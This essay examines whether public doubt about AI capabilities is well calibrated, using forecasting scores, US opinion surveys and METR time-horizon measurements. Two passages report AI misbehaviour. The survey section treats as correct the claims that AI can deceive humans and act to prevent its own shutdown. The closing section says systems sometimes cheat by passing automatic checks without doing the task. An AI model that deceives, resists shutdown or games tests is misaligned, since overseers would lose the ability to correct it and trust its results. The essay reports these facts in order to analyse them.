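# Is Public Skepticism About AI Capabilities Well Calibrated?

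## What would it mean for public views of AI to be well calibrated?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people once thought only a human mind could do, such as writing, translating, programming or proving theorems. Experts disagree widely about how far and how fast it will advance. Leaders of the largest AI companies have predicted systems at or above human level between 2026 and 2029 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*), while some economists expect little more than a modest rise in productivity. Much of the public leans toward doubt, at least in the United States, where most of the survey evidence comes from. In a February 2026 poll of Americans, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used AI, 23% used it regularly, and 58% trusted it not much or not at all.

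Public views of AI are well calibrated if people's confidence in their claims about AI matches how often those claims turn out to be true. Of all the claims that a person holds with 70% confidence, about 70% should be true. We can learn almost nothing about calibration from a single claim, since even a well-calibrated person's 70% claims turn out false about three times in ten.

The idea of calibration developed in weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, examined 85 forecasts in which a forecaster gave a probability of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecaster clearly knew something, since it rained more often when the forecasts were higher, but the highest forecasts were far too high. Similarly, a person can be well informed about AI but badly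 calibrated.

### Ten milestones and five forecasters

Suppose five of ten AI milestones happen by the deadline. A doubter had given each milestone a 10% chance, an enthusiast 90%, and someone undecided 50%. The Brier score measures how accurate each person's forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

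The doubter's gap is 0.9 for each of the five milestones that happened, which squares to 0.81, and 0.1 for each of the five that did not, which squares to 0.01. The doubter's score is the average of these squares, 0.41. The enthusiast also scores 0.41, but with the larger gaps on the milestones that did not happen. The fence-sitter's gap is 0.5 for every milestone, so the score is 0.25.

The fence-sitter is perfectly calibrated, since half of the milestones they put at 50% happened. But they gave every milestone the same chance, so their forecasts didn't help anyone tell which five to prepare for. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes a similar weather forecaster, called "climatological", who issues the long-run average every day and passes the standard check for calibration. This forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far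 forecasts move away from the base rate (how often such things happen in general). Sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so a forecaster can be sharp and still be wrong. The paper therefore puts calibration first, recommending "the sharper the better, subject to calibration".

A fourth person, the sorter, can tell likely milestones from unlikely ones. The sorter gives 80% to five of them, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. The sorter is as well calibrated as the fence-sitter and much sharper, and scores 0.16. A fifth person sorts the milestones the same way but gives 100% to the likely five and 0% to the rest.

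| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 10% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Enthusiast | 90% for all ten | 0.16 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Fence-sitter | 50% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sorter | 80% for five, 20% for five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident sorter | 100% for five, 0% for five | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The two middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the score:

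Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the milestones given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separated milestones that happened from those that didn't. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate × (1 − the base rate), here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and is the same for every forecaster.

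The two sorters also show why accuracy, in the everyday sense of being right or wrong, is a different thing from calibration. If "more likely than not" counts as a yes, both got eight out of ten. The overconfident one still scores worse, because two of the certainties were false. Brier wrote of forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it that such a person "is fooling nobody but himself". (His own version of the score adds up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the values used here.)

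Ten milestones is a small sample, and the sorter's perfect record could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the doubter's record. If 10% had been the right probability for each milestone, and the milestones were independent, five or more would have happened only about once in 600 tries. But AI milestones are not independent. A single better model may reach several in one month, so ten milestones can amount to far fewer than ten independent tests. The same problem applies to real scorecards of AI predictions.

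### Caution, and the missing base rate

Whether it is cautious to give dramatic claims low probabilities depends on which mistake would do more harm. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, notes in its guide to checking forecasts that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, can be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, even though doing so is heavily penalized under squared-error scoring. Someone who fears being fooled by a sales pitch will lower their AI forecasts, and someone who fears being caught unprepared will raise them. Both are being cautious, but their forecasts are not calibrated. It seems better to keep the probability honest and be cautious in acting on it. For example, a pilot who thinks fog is unlikely can still carry enough fuel to reach another airport.

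Weather forecasters also have a long record, which AI forecasters lack. Brier advised a forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another to state the frequency in the climate statistics. There are no such statistics for AI milestones, so people fall back on some other reference. A natural one is what meteorologists call persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today. CAWCR lists it among the unskilled forecasts that a skilled forecaster ought to beat. Persistence does well for things that change slowly, but it always underestimates a quantity that grows quickly. People who rely on it may sincerely feel that they are refusing to speculate.

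### How researchers get a forecast that they can score

One probability is enough to forecast an event that either happens or does not, but forecasting a quantity takes more. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes two formats for quantities. Researchers can divide the range of possible values into bins and collect a probability for each, or they can ask for percentiles.

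Murphy and colleagues mostly ask for percentiles in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, as estimated by a later edition of a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study based on workers' own reports. Each forecaster gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, which are the values they thought the outcome had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The typical expert answered 9%, 18% and 28%.

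For ranges, calibration means that about half of all outcomes fall between the forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles. If most fall outside, the ranges were too narrow, even if the medians were good. The scoring rule in LEAP penalizes errors unequally, so that a forecaster's best strategy is to report the percentiles they believe. If the 25th percentile is 9%, for example, an outcome of 5% gets three times the penalty of an outcome of 13%, although both miss by four points. At the 75th percentile, the penalties are reversed.

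Even a careful question can rely on an uncertain baseline. The forecasters saw a starting value of 2% for work hours, from an early version of a working paper. A revised version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, so the present value was uncertain by a factor of about four.

Few people have made enough scored forecasts for anyone to judge their calibration. The exception is superforecasters, who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a tournament funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or did very well on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open. Their record is a good reason to take their views on AI seriously, but they built it mainly on geopolitical questions, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

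### What would make "AI is overhyped" false?

Pollsters mostly don't ask for forecasts. In the same February 2026 poll, YouGov found that a majority of Americans think companies are investing too much in AI, which is about as close as a standard poll question gets to "AI is overhyped". No outcome would make this answer wrong, because it has no date or threshold and "too much" depends on what the money was supposed to achieve.

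To score the opinion, someone has to translate it into a claim that could prove false. One candidate is "global private investment in AI will be lower in 2030 than it was in 2024", when it stood at $130 billion in the series that LEAP uses. This is not quite what the respondent meant, since investment could keep rising and still be a waste. "Most companies that bought AI tools will report no gain in profit from them by 2028" is perhaps closer, but it raises the question of whose reports to believe. Every such translation loses something, and the respondent may fairly object to being marked wrong on a claim they never made.

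Writing the rules also takes a lot of work. One LEAP question concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. It holds hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve, written so that a guess succeeds less than 1% of the time. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would reach by certain dates. Murphy and colleagues fixed in advance who would report the score, and what they would do if the problems changed, the reports stopped, or the problems had turned up in a model's training data. They still threw out another question, about AI in school lessons, after finding that forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

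People's reports that AI's progress surprised them do not establish that they had underrated it. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported in March that a slight majority of Americans say AI is developing faster than they expected. But the pollsters had no record of what these people expected beforehand, and people may misremember their expectations. Even if their memories are accurate, the development of AI so far is one outcome that everyone observed, and a single outcome can surprise most of a well-calibrated group in the same direction. Persistent surprise over many separate developments would be much stronger evidence of poor calibration.

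### Four claims that pass for one

Skepticism about AI usually combines at least four claims, and a person can hold any of them without the others.

1. AI cannot do much now. Present-day tests bear on this, including benchmarks and trials in which AI systems and people attempt the same work. A good deal hangs on the word "can". Murphy and colleagues count a capability as achieved only if some system can do the thing at no more than the cost of a professional's time, and about as reliably as the professional would. People who have in mind the best result a system ever produced will disagree with people who have in mind what it does every time, even when they agree on the facts.

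2. AI will not improve much soon. This is a forecast, so only dated predictions and the passage of time can settle it, though past trends count for something. One of the trends that researchers follow is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The doubling time is how long that length takes to double.

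3. AI is not useful in practice. Here the evidence is on use, productivity and jobs. It can point the other way from the test results, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work and life, has its own pace. Murphy and colleagues told their panelists to keep the two apart when judging general progress, since regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from tasks that it is able to do.

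4. Its makers exaggerate. To check this, one needs a list of what companies said and independent results to put beside it.

The fourth claim makes the first seem better supported than it is. Suppose a company announces that its system handles 90% of some kind of task, a skeptic guesses 20%, and an independent test then finds 60%. The skeptic was right that the company exaggerated, but the skeptic's guess was off by 40 points and the company's figure by 30. Being right about the exaggeration feels like being right about everything in dispute, which may be part of why people so rarely separate the four claims.

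Distrust is separate from skepticism about AI's capabilities. Gallup (2026) describes young American adults as becoming more skeptical of AI, in a survey where 27% of Americans said they trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use it responsibly, down from 31% a year before. Those answers about trust are judgments about how businesses behave. Someone may trust businesses less with AI because they think it is extremely capable, and no benchmark score would show that their distrust is mistaken.

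### Who is "the public"?

Average confidence in AI can stay nearly the same while the views of different groups change substantially. In late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, but overall confidence had barely changed, at 46%.

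Averaging can also make the public look better calibrated than its members are. Suppose the public is half doubters and half enthusiasts from the ten-milestone example. Each person scores 0.41, but their average forecast is 50% for each milestone, which scores 0.25. The public as a whole therefore looks calibrated even though none of its members are. An average forecast is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it, and Murphy and colleagues rely on this when they report group medians. But individuals choose a course of study or vote based on their own beliefs.

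Disagreement between people is also easy to confuse with each person's own uncertainty. On the work-hours question, the typical expert's own range was 9% to 28%, while the middle half of the experts' medians fell between 9% and 30%. The two ranges are nearly the same, but the first shows how unsure a typical expert was and the second shows how much the experts disagreed. A poll that collects one answer per person can measure only disagreement.

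LEAP's public sample of about 1,400 consists largely of people who were especially active in the institute's earlier studies. It is weighted to match the US population on age, sex, race, income, education and party. The median participant spent 29 minutes on each survey. Weighting can correct for having too few older Republicans, one of the gaps the researchers had to fill, but it cannot show what people who would never spend that long on forecasting questions think about AI.

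## What do members of the public think AI can do?

The best-known polls on AI measure how people feel about it, which is weak evidence of what they think it can do. A few surveys since 2024 have included questions about AI's abilities. The Americans surveyed mostly know that chatbots make mistakes and recognize a fair number of the things AI can already do, but they have some odd ideas about how it does them.

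Evidence from other countries is limited. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, but focused on how they use generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or music), how they think it will affect society, and how they feel about its use in journalism.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

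In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organization, asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind. The most common answer was chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that reply to typed questions, at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Two people can give opposite answers about "AI" without disagreeing if one is judging a chatbot and the other a robot from a film.

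People may also overlook much of the AI they use. In an August 2024 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 27% of US adults thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day. When Pew asked AI experts how often they thought people in the US did so, 79% said at least several times a day. Perhaps the experts assumed that other people use AI as often as they do. It's also plausible that most people don't count spam filters and film recommendations as AI, and so judge the technology by its most visible products.

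### Questions about trust

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 76% of Americans said they can trust the information AI generates "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". That share was about the same in April 2025, even though the share who had used AI to research a topic they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% between the two polls, and the share who had never used AI fell from 33% to 27%.

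A computer scientist at Quinnipiac called this contradiction between use and trust "striking", but I think the two fit together easily enough.

 Someone who expects a chatbot to be wrong now and then can still use it and check the answers that matter.

The Quinnipiac question is closer to a test of calibration than most, because it is about how often something is true. But the pollsters did not attach a number to "some of the time" or specify which AI system or what kind of information they meant. "Can trust" is also ambiguous. If a chatbot is right nine times in ten but its wrong answers look just like its right ones, a careful person might say they can't trust it, meaning that they have to check its answers, without underrating it.

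The level of distrust also depends on the product and the wording. Many search engines now show an AI-written summary with their results. About half of Americans who have seen these summaries have at least some trust in them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults. "At least some trust" is a weaker standard than trusting AI "most of the time", which 18% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose, or "almost all of the time", which 3% chose.

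Another Quinnipiac question separates trust from beliefs about ability almost completely. The pollsters asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on the human alone, and 81% wanted both. Wanting both may be sensible, since a second reader can catch some of the first one's mistakes. Respondents were answering on the assumption that the AI was better, so their answers can't show that they think it is worse.

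### Which abilities people recognize

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, has the most direct questions about present ability. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already had it, would have it within two to three years, in four to nine years, in ten or more years, or never, or that they were not sure. The firm then scored the answers out of 16 against its own key of what AI could do.

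Most people did moderately well in Bryson Gillette's survey, with 61% giving 8 to 11 correct answers, 24% giving 12 or more, and 15% giving fewer than 8. Many respondents knew that AI can recommend films and products and translate correctly. Many also said that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company, which the answer key counts as correct. Just under half knew that AI can deceive humans, and fewer knew that it can take actions to prevent people from shutting it down. Those who got these last two wrong underestimated some of AI's more worrying abilities.

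Someone who denies that AI can do things it does and someone who credits it with things it can't do could both get nine answers right, so the total score is a limited measure of skepticism. The answer key is also open to dispute. Tests can settle whether AI translates correctly, but it's much less clear what test would settle whether it feels emotions. And since respondents gave no probabilities, the survey measures how much people know but not whether they are as sure as they should be.

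The survey suggests that people can be wary of AI without thinking it is weak, contrary to a common assumption. Among the top scorers, 71% thought that developers should never build "expert-level AI", or should build it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe, compared with 45% of the bottom scorers. The top scorers were also older and more often college-educated, which may explain part of the difference. Daily users and people who described their own knowledge as advanced had views closer to those of the bottom group, so neither experience with AI nor confidence in one's knowledge of it reliably indicates a high score.

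Respondents also expected AI to improve quickly. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of the survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years. They had read a demanding description of such AI, which included doing original research without guidance, matching specialist doctors and carrying out multi-year business plans. The description also mentioned that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such systems, which may have made the prospect seem closer. Many of these respondents thought AI couldn't run a company in 2025, but about half expected it to be doing work of that kind by 2027.

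### How people think chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, of whom 42% had never used a chatbot. They published the full dataset, which an academic blogger analyzed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% said that these systems learned to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for them.

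People did worst when asked how a chatbot answers questions. Of those surveyed, 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next based on patterns it learned. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Regular users did no better, at 27%.

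The blog post treats the database idea as a cause of overtrust, which means relying on an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. That seems right for questions of fact, since people expect a database to contain checked information. But the same idea could lead people to underrate AI on other tasks. A database can't fix a bug in a program that someone wrote this morning, so a person who thinks of a chatbot as a database has no reason to expect it to fix one. Knowing the correct answer, "Guessing what words should come next," doesn't help people much in judging ability either. It describes the process accurately, but it also sounds like something that could never solve a hard math problem.

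Some of the wrong answers are also partly right. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, and companies train them partly on answers that people have written or rated. The 23% of respondents who thought that "people typed in answers to millions of questions" described a real but small part of the process.

### Whether people know that AI makes things up

A chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents something false or invented as fact. In the Searchlight data, 51% of people gave the right meaning of the term. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. People can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the term, so these answers don't support the blog post's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

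Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 40% agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but 74% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53% had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

Eom and colleagues also recorded whether people agreed or disagreed "strongly" or "slightly", which allows a rough check of calibration. Five of their statements are clearly true or clearly false. The table below, calculated from their published percentages, shows how often people who agreed or disagreed with these statements were right.

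| Statement | True? | Right, among strong answers | Right, among slight answers | Neither agreed nor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may get a factual question wrong | Yes | 91% | 84% | 25% |
| A definitive answer might still be wrong | Yes | 96% | 91% | 20% |
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth | No | 84% | 65% | 31% |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | No | 83% | 69% | 36% |
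| AI connected to the internet never makes things up | No | 94% | 79% | 24% |

People with strong opinions were right more often than people with slight ones on all five statements, as one would expect if people had some sense of how much they know. The result is encouraging but limited, because "strongly" isn't a probability and five statements are very few. All five are also about whether AI ever makes mistakes, so someone who thinks that chatbots are wrong nine times in ten would get every one of them right. The statements can therefore be used to identify people who trust AI completely, such as the 18% who agreed that a well-written prompt always gets the truth, but not people who trust it far too little.

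Opinion was more divided on the same survey's statements about what generative AI can do. About half (49%) agreed that it can produce reliable content, and 26% disagreed. Only 26% agreed that it can distinguish what is true from what is false, and 22% that it can make the right decisions without human supervision. The correct answers again depend on whether "can" means sometimes or every time.

### The gap between experts and the public

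Comparisons between the public and experts often rely on two surveys that Pew Research Center ran in the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 US adults and one of 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive impact on the US over the next 20 years, compared with about 16% of the public. Similarly, 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public.

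People can expect harm from AI, just as they can distrust businesses, and still think AI very capable, so these questions don't measure beliefs about its ability. In the same survey, 40% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would think on its own within 20 years, but only 17% thought it as likely that AI would make humans more productive. Pew also found that similar shares of the public (66%) and the experts (70%) were extremely or very concerned about AI giving others inaccurate information.

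Pew also asked a set of questions, which get much less attention, about what AI can do now. Respondents said whether AI "today" would do each of eight things better than, worse than, or about the same as people whose job it is to do them. The table leaves out the "about the same" answers.

| Task | Public: better | Public: worse | Public: not sure | Experts: better | Experts: worse | Experts: not sure |
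|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive someone somewhere | 19% | 37% | 23% | 51% | 26% | 5% |
| Provide customer service | 19% | 47% | 16% | 42% | 38% | 4% |
| Decide who gets a loan | 19% | 39% | 23% | 41% | 31% | 10% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 26% | 33% | 26% | 41% | 31% | 9% |
| Write a news story | 19% | 41% | 20% | 33% | 47% | 4% |
| Decide who gets parole | 10% | 49% | 29% | 20% | 48% | 16% |
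| Make a hiring decision | 11% | 51% | 22% | 19% | 55% | 8% |
| Write a song | 14% | 43% | 23% | 16% | 62% | 6% |

The gap between experts and the public varies widely by task. It is 32 points for driving and two for writing a song. Experts more often said that AI would do better, but for songs, news stories and hiring decisions they also more often said that it would do worse, because far fewer of them were unsure.

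Uncertainty accounts for some of the gap. On medical diagnosis, 26% of the public and 41% of the experts said that AI would do better, a gap of 15 points. Without the people who were not sure, the figures are 35% and 46%, a gap of 11 points. On driving, leaving them out only narrows the gap from 32 points to 29. So the public does seem to have had a lower opinion than the experts of AI drivers in 2024, while on diagnosis some of the difference was that more of the public were unsure. "Not sure" may well be the better-calibrated answer for someone who knows little about the task.

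The experts' answers are not necessarily correct. Pew Research Center drew its expert sample from authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some conferences covered technical research, and others covered the social science, ethics or business of AI, or its use in health care, finance and government. Someone who presented a paper on AI in banking may know no more about self-driving cars than an interested newspaper reader. Pew also did not weight the responses because, it explains, there is no definitive count of AI experts to weight them to. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points accounts for chance variation in who answered, but not for whether conference authors and presenters are the right people to ask.

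The experts also disagreed with one another. On driving, the task on which they rated AI highest, 51% said it would do better than a professional and 26% said worse. Crash records could show which of them were right, at least for particular vehicles on particular roads. It's unclear what evidence would show whether AI writes songs better than a professional.

Both groups were answering about AI as it was in the second half of 2024. Some of the 33% of the public who said AI would make worse diagnoses than a doctor may have been right then and would be wrong if they gave the same answer now.

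## How fast have AI systems improved, and how good are the measurements?

Opinions about what AI can do go out of date as fast as AI improves. The best-known measurements of that speed come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On METR's tasks, most of which involve programming, the best systems progressed in about three years from work that takes a skilled person four minutes to work that takes sixteen hours or more. Critics have found real faults in these measurements. Most make recent systems look better than they are, but none is nearly large enough to account for the growth. It is much less clear how far the growth carries over to work that is messier than a test.

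### How METR builds a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. A computer can check the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR has no usable human time, an expert estimates the length.

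An AI system then attempts every task several times and either passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The formula that METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its own method is equivalent to this one:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

If a task is as long as the horizon, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, so the horizon in the formula is the 50% time horizon. The slope measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the horizon and slope that best fit each system's results.

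Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1. Its chance of success on a two-hour task is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Its chance on a 32-hour task is 20%. With a slope of 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be eight hours, but the 80% horizon would be half an hour.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an AI system can work alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task.

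### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five estimates in the table come from METR (2026), which recalculated the horizons of 14 systems in January using a larger set of tasks. OpenAI makes GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic makes the Claude systems.

| System | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
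| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | 16 hours or more | Beyond METR's reliable range |

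The 2025 values are slightly too high. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its recent time horizon estimates by up to 20%.

One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that METR's time horizon doubled about eight times from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. METR then ran out of hard tasks. None of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in a February progress report. Since May, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

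Estimates for later systems therefore vary widely. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from a different measure and estimated 30 to 40 hours. One Useful Thing mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with new evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

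### How long does a doubling take?

In METR's January figures, the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 onward, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. These rates lead to very different extrapolations. The horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold at 131 days, and about 17-fold at 89 days.

The estimates differ partly because growth sped up, so a trend line that starts later is steeper. They also depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier, smaller set, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper although the systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

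The units may exaggerate some of the early growth too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems of early 2024 still had horizons in that easier range, so I suspect the 89-day figure partly reflects where the trend line starts. The doublings since Claude 3.7 Sonnet are outside that range.

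### A broader index

Most benchmarks are informative only for a short time. At first, weak systems all score 0% even if some are better than others, and a few years later every leading system scores close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method uses systems that took both an easy benchmark and a hard one to estimate how much harder the hard one is, which makes it possible to compare two systems that never took the same test. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the resulting scores as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

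The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024, the trend has been about 14 points a year. A point means nothing by itself, but according to Naam's skeptical November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the systems METR has rated. At that rate, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings, or one about every four months. This roughly matches METR's recent trend, as it should, because the conversion comes from METR's data. The index is more useful for the months after METR's tasks ran out, when it kept rising at about the same pace.

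It is unclear whether AI progress has sped up in every area. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all weighted toward programming and mathematics. Companies have trained their systems heavily in these areas, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that systems attempt without outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

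AI progress may have sped up further in ways the public can't see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's November 2026 report on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic has not released. From the public models alone, one could reasonably conclude that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Mythos. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

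### How much do the faults lower the numbers?

METR's January task set contains only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. It relies on estimates for the others, and its March analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated. METR's rough guess is that correcting for this would cut the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that David Rein of METR has stressed that people should take METR's warnings about noise literally.

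The shape of the fitted curve also favors strong systems. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, which flattens its curve and raises its 50% horizon. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons, in some cases doubling them.

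Test questions may also have appeared in a system's training data. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other systems' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop comes from a few optimization problems of a kind Opus 4.6 is good at. The lower figure is still longer than METR's earlier estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5.

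Applying the cuts of 30%, 35% and 40% in full to Opus 4.6 surely overstates the correction, since the cuts overlap. Doing so would give it a time horizon of a little over three hours, about 56 times GPT-4's, compared with about 200 times on METR's figures. The average doubling time between the two systems would be six months rather than four and a half. Corrections of this size would matter to someone planning to hand over a day's work, but time horizons would still be rising.

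Some corrections would raise METR's time horizons. Its task lengths leave out people who tried and failed, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for these failures lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

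This result helps in judging Witkin's complaint in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. If those people were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would still be correct. A bias that grew with task length would distort the trend as well. This could happen if, for example, METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

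Cheating makes a larger difference to individual estimates. AI systems sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious attempts by hand. In June 2026 METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The lowest estimate would put the system level with Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. One result like this doesn't undo the growth of the previous three years, but it means we can't learn much from METR's older tasks about what happened in mid-2026.

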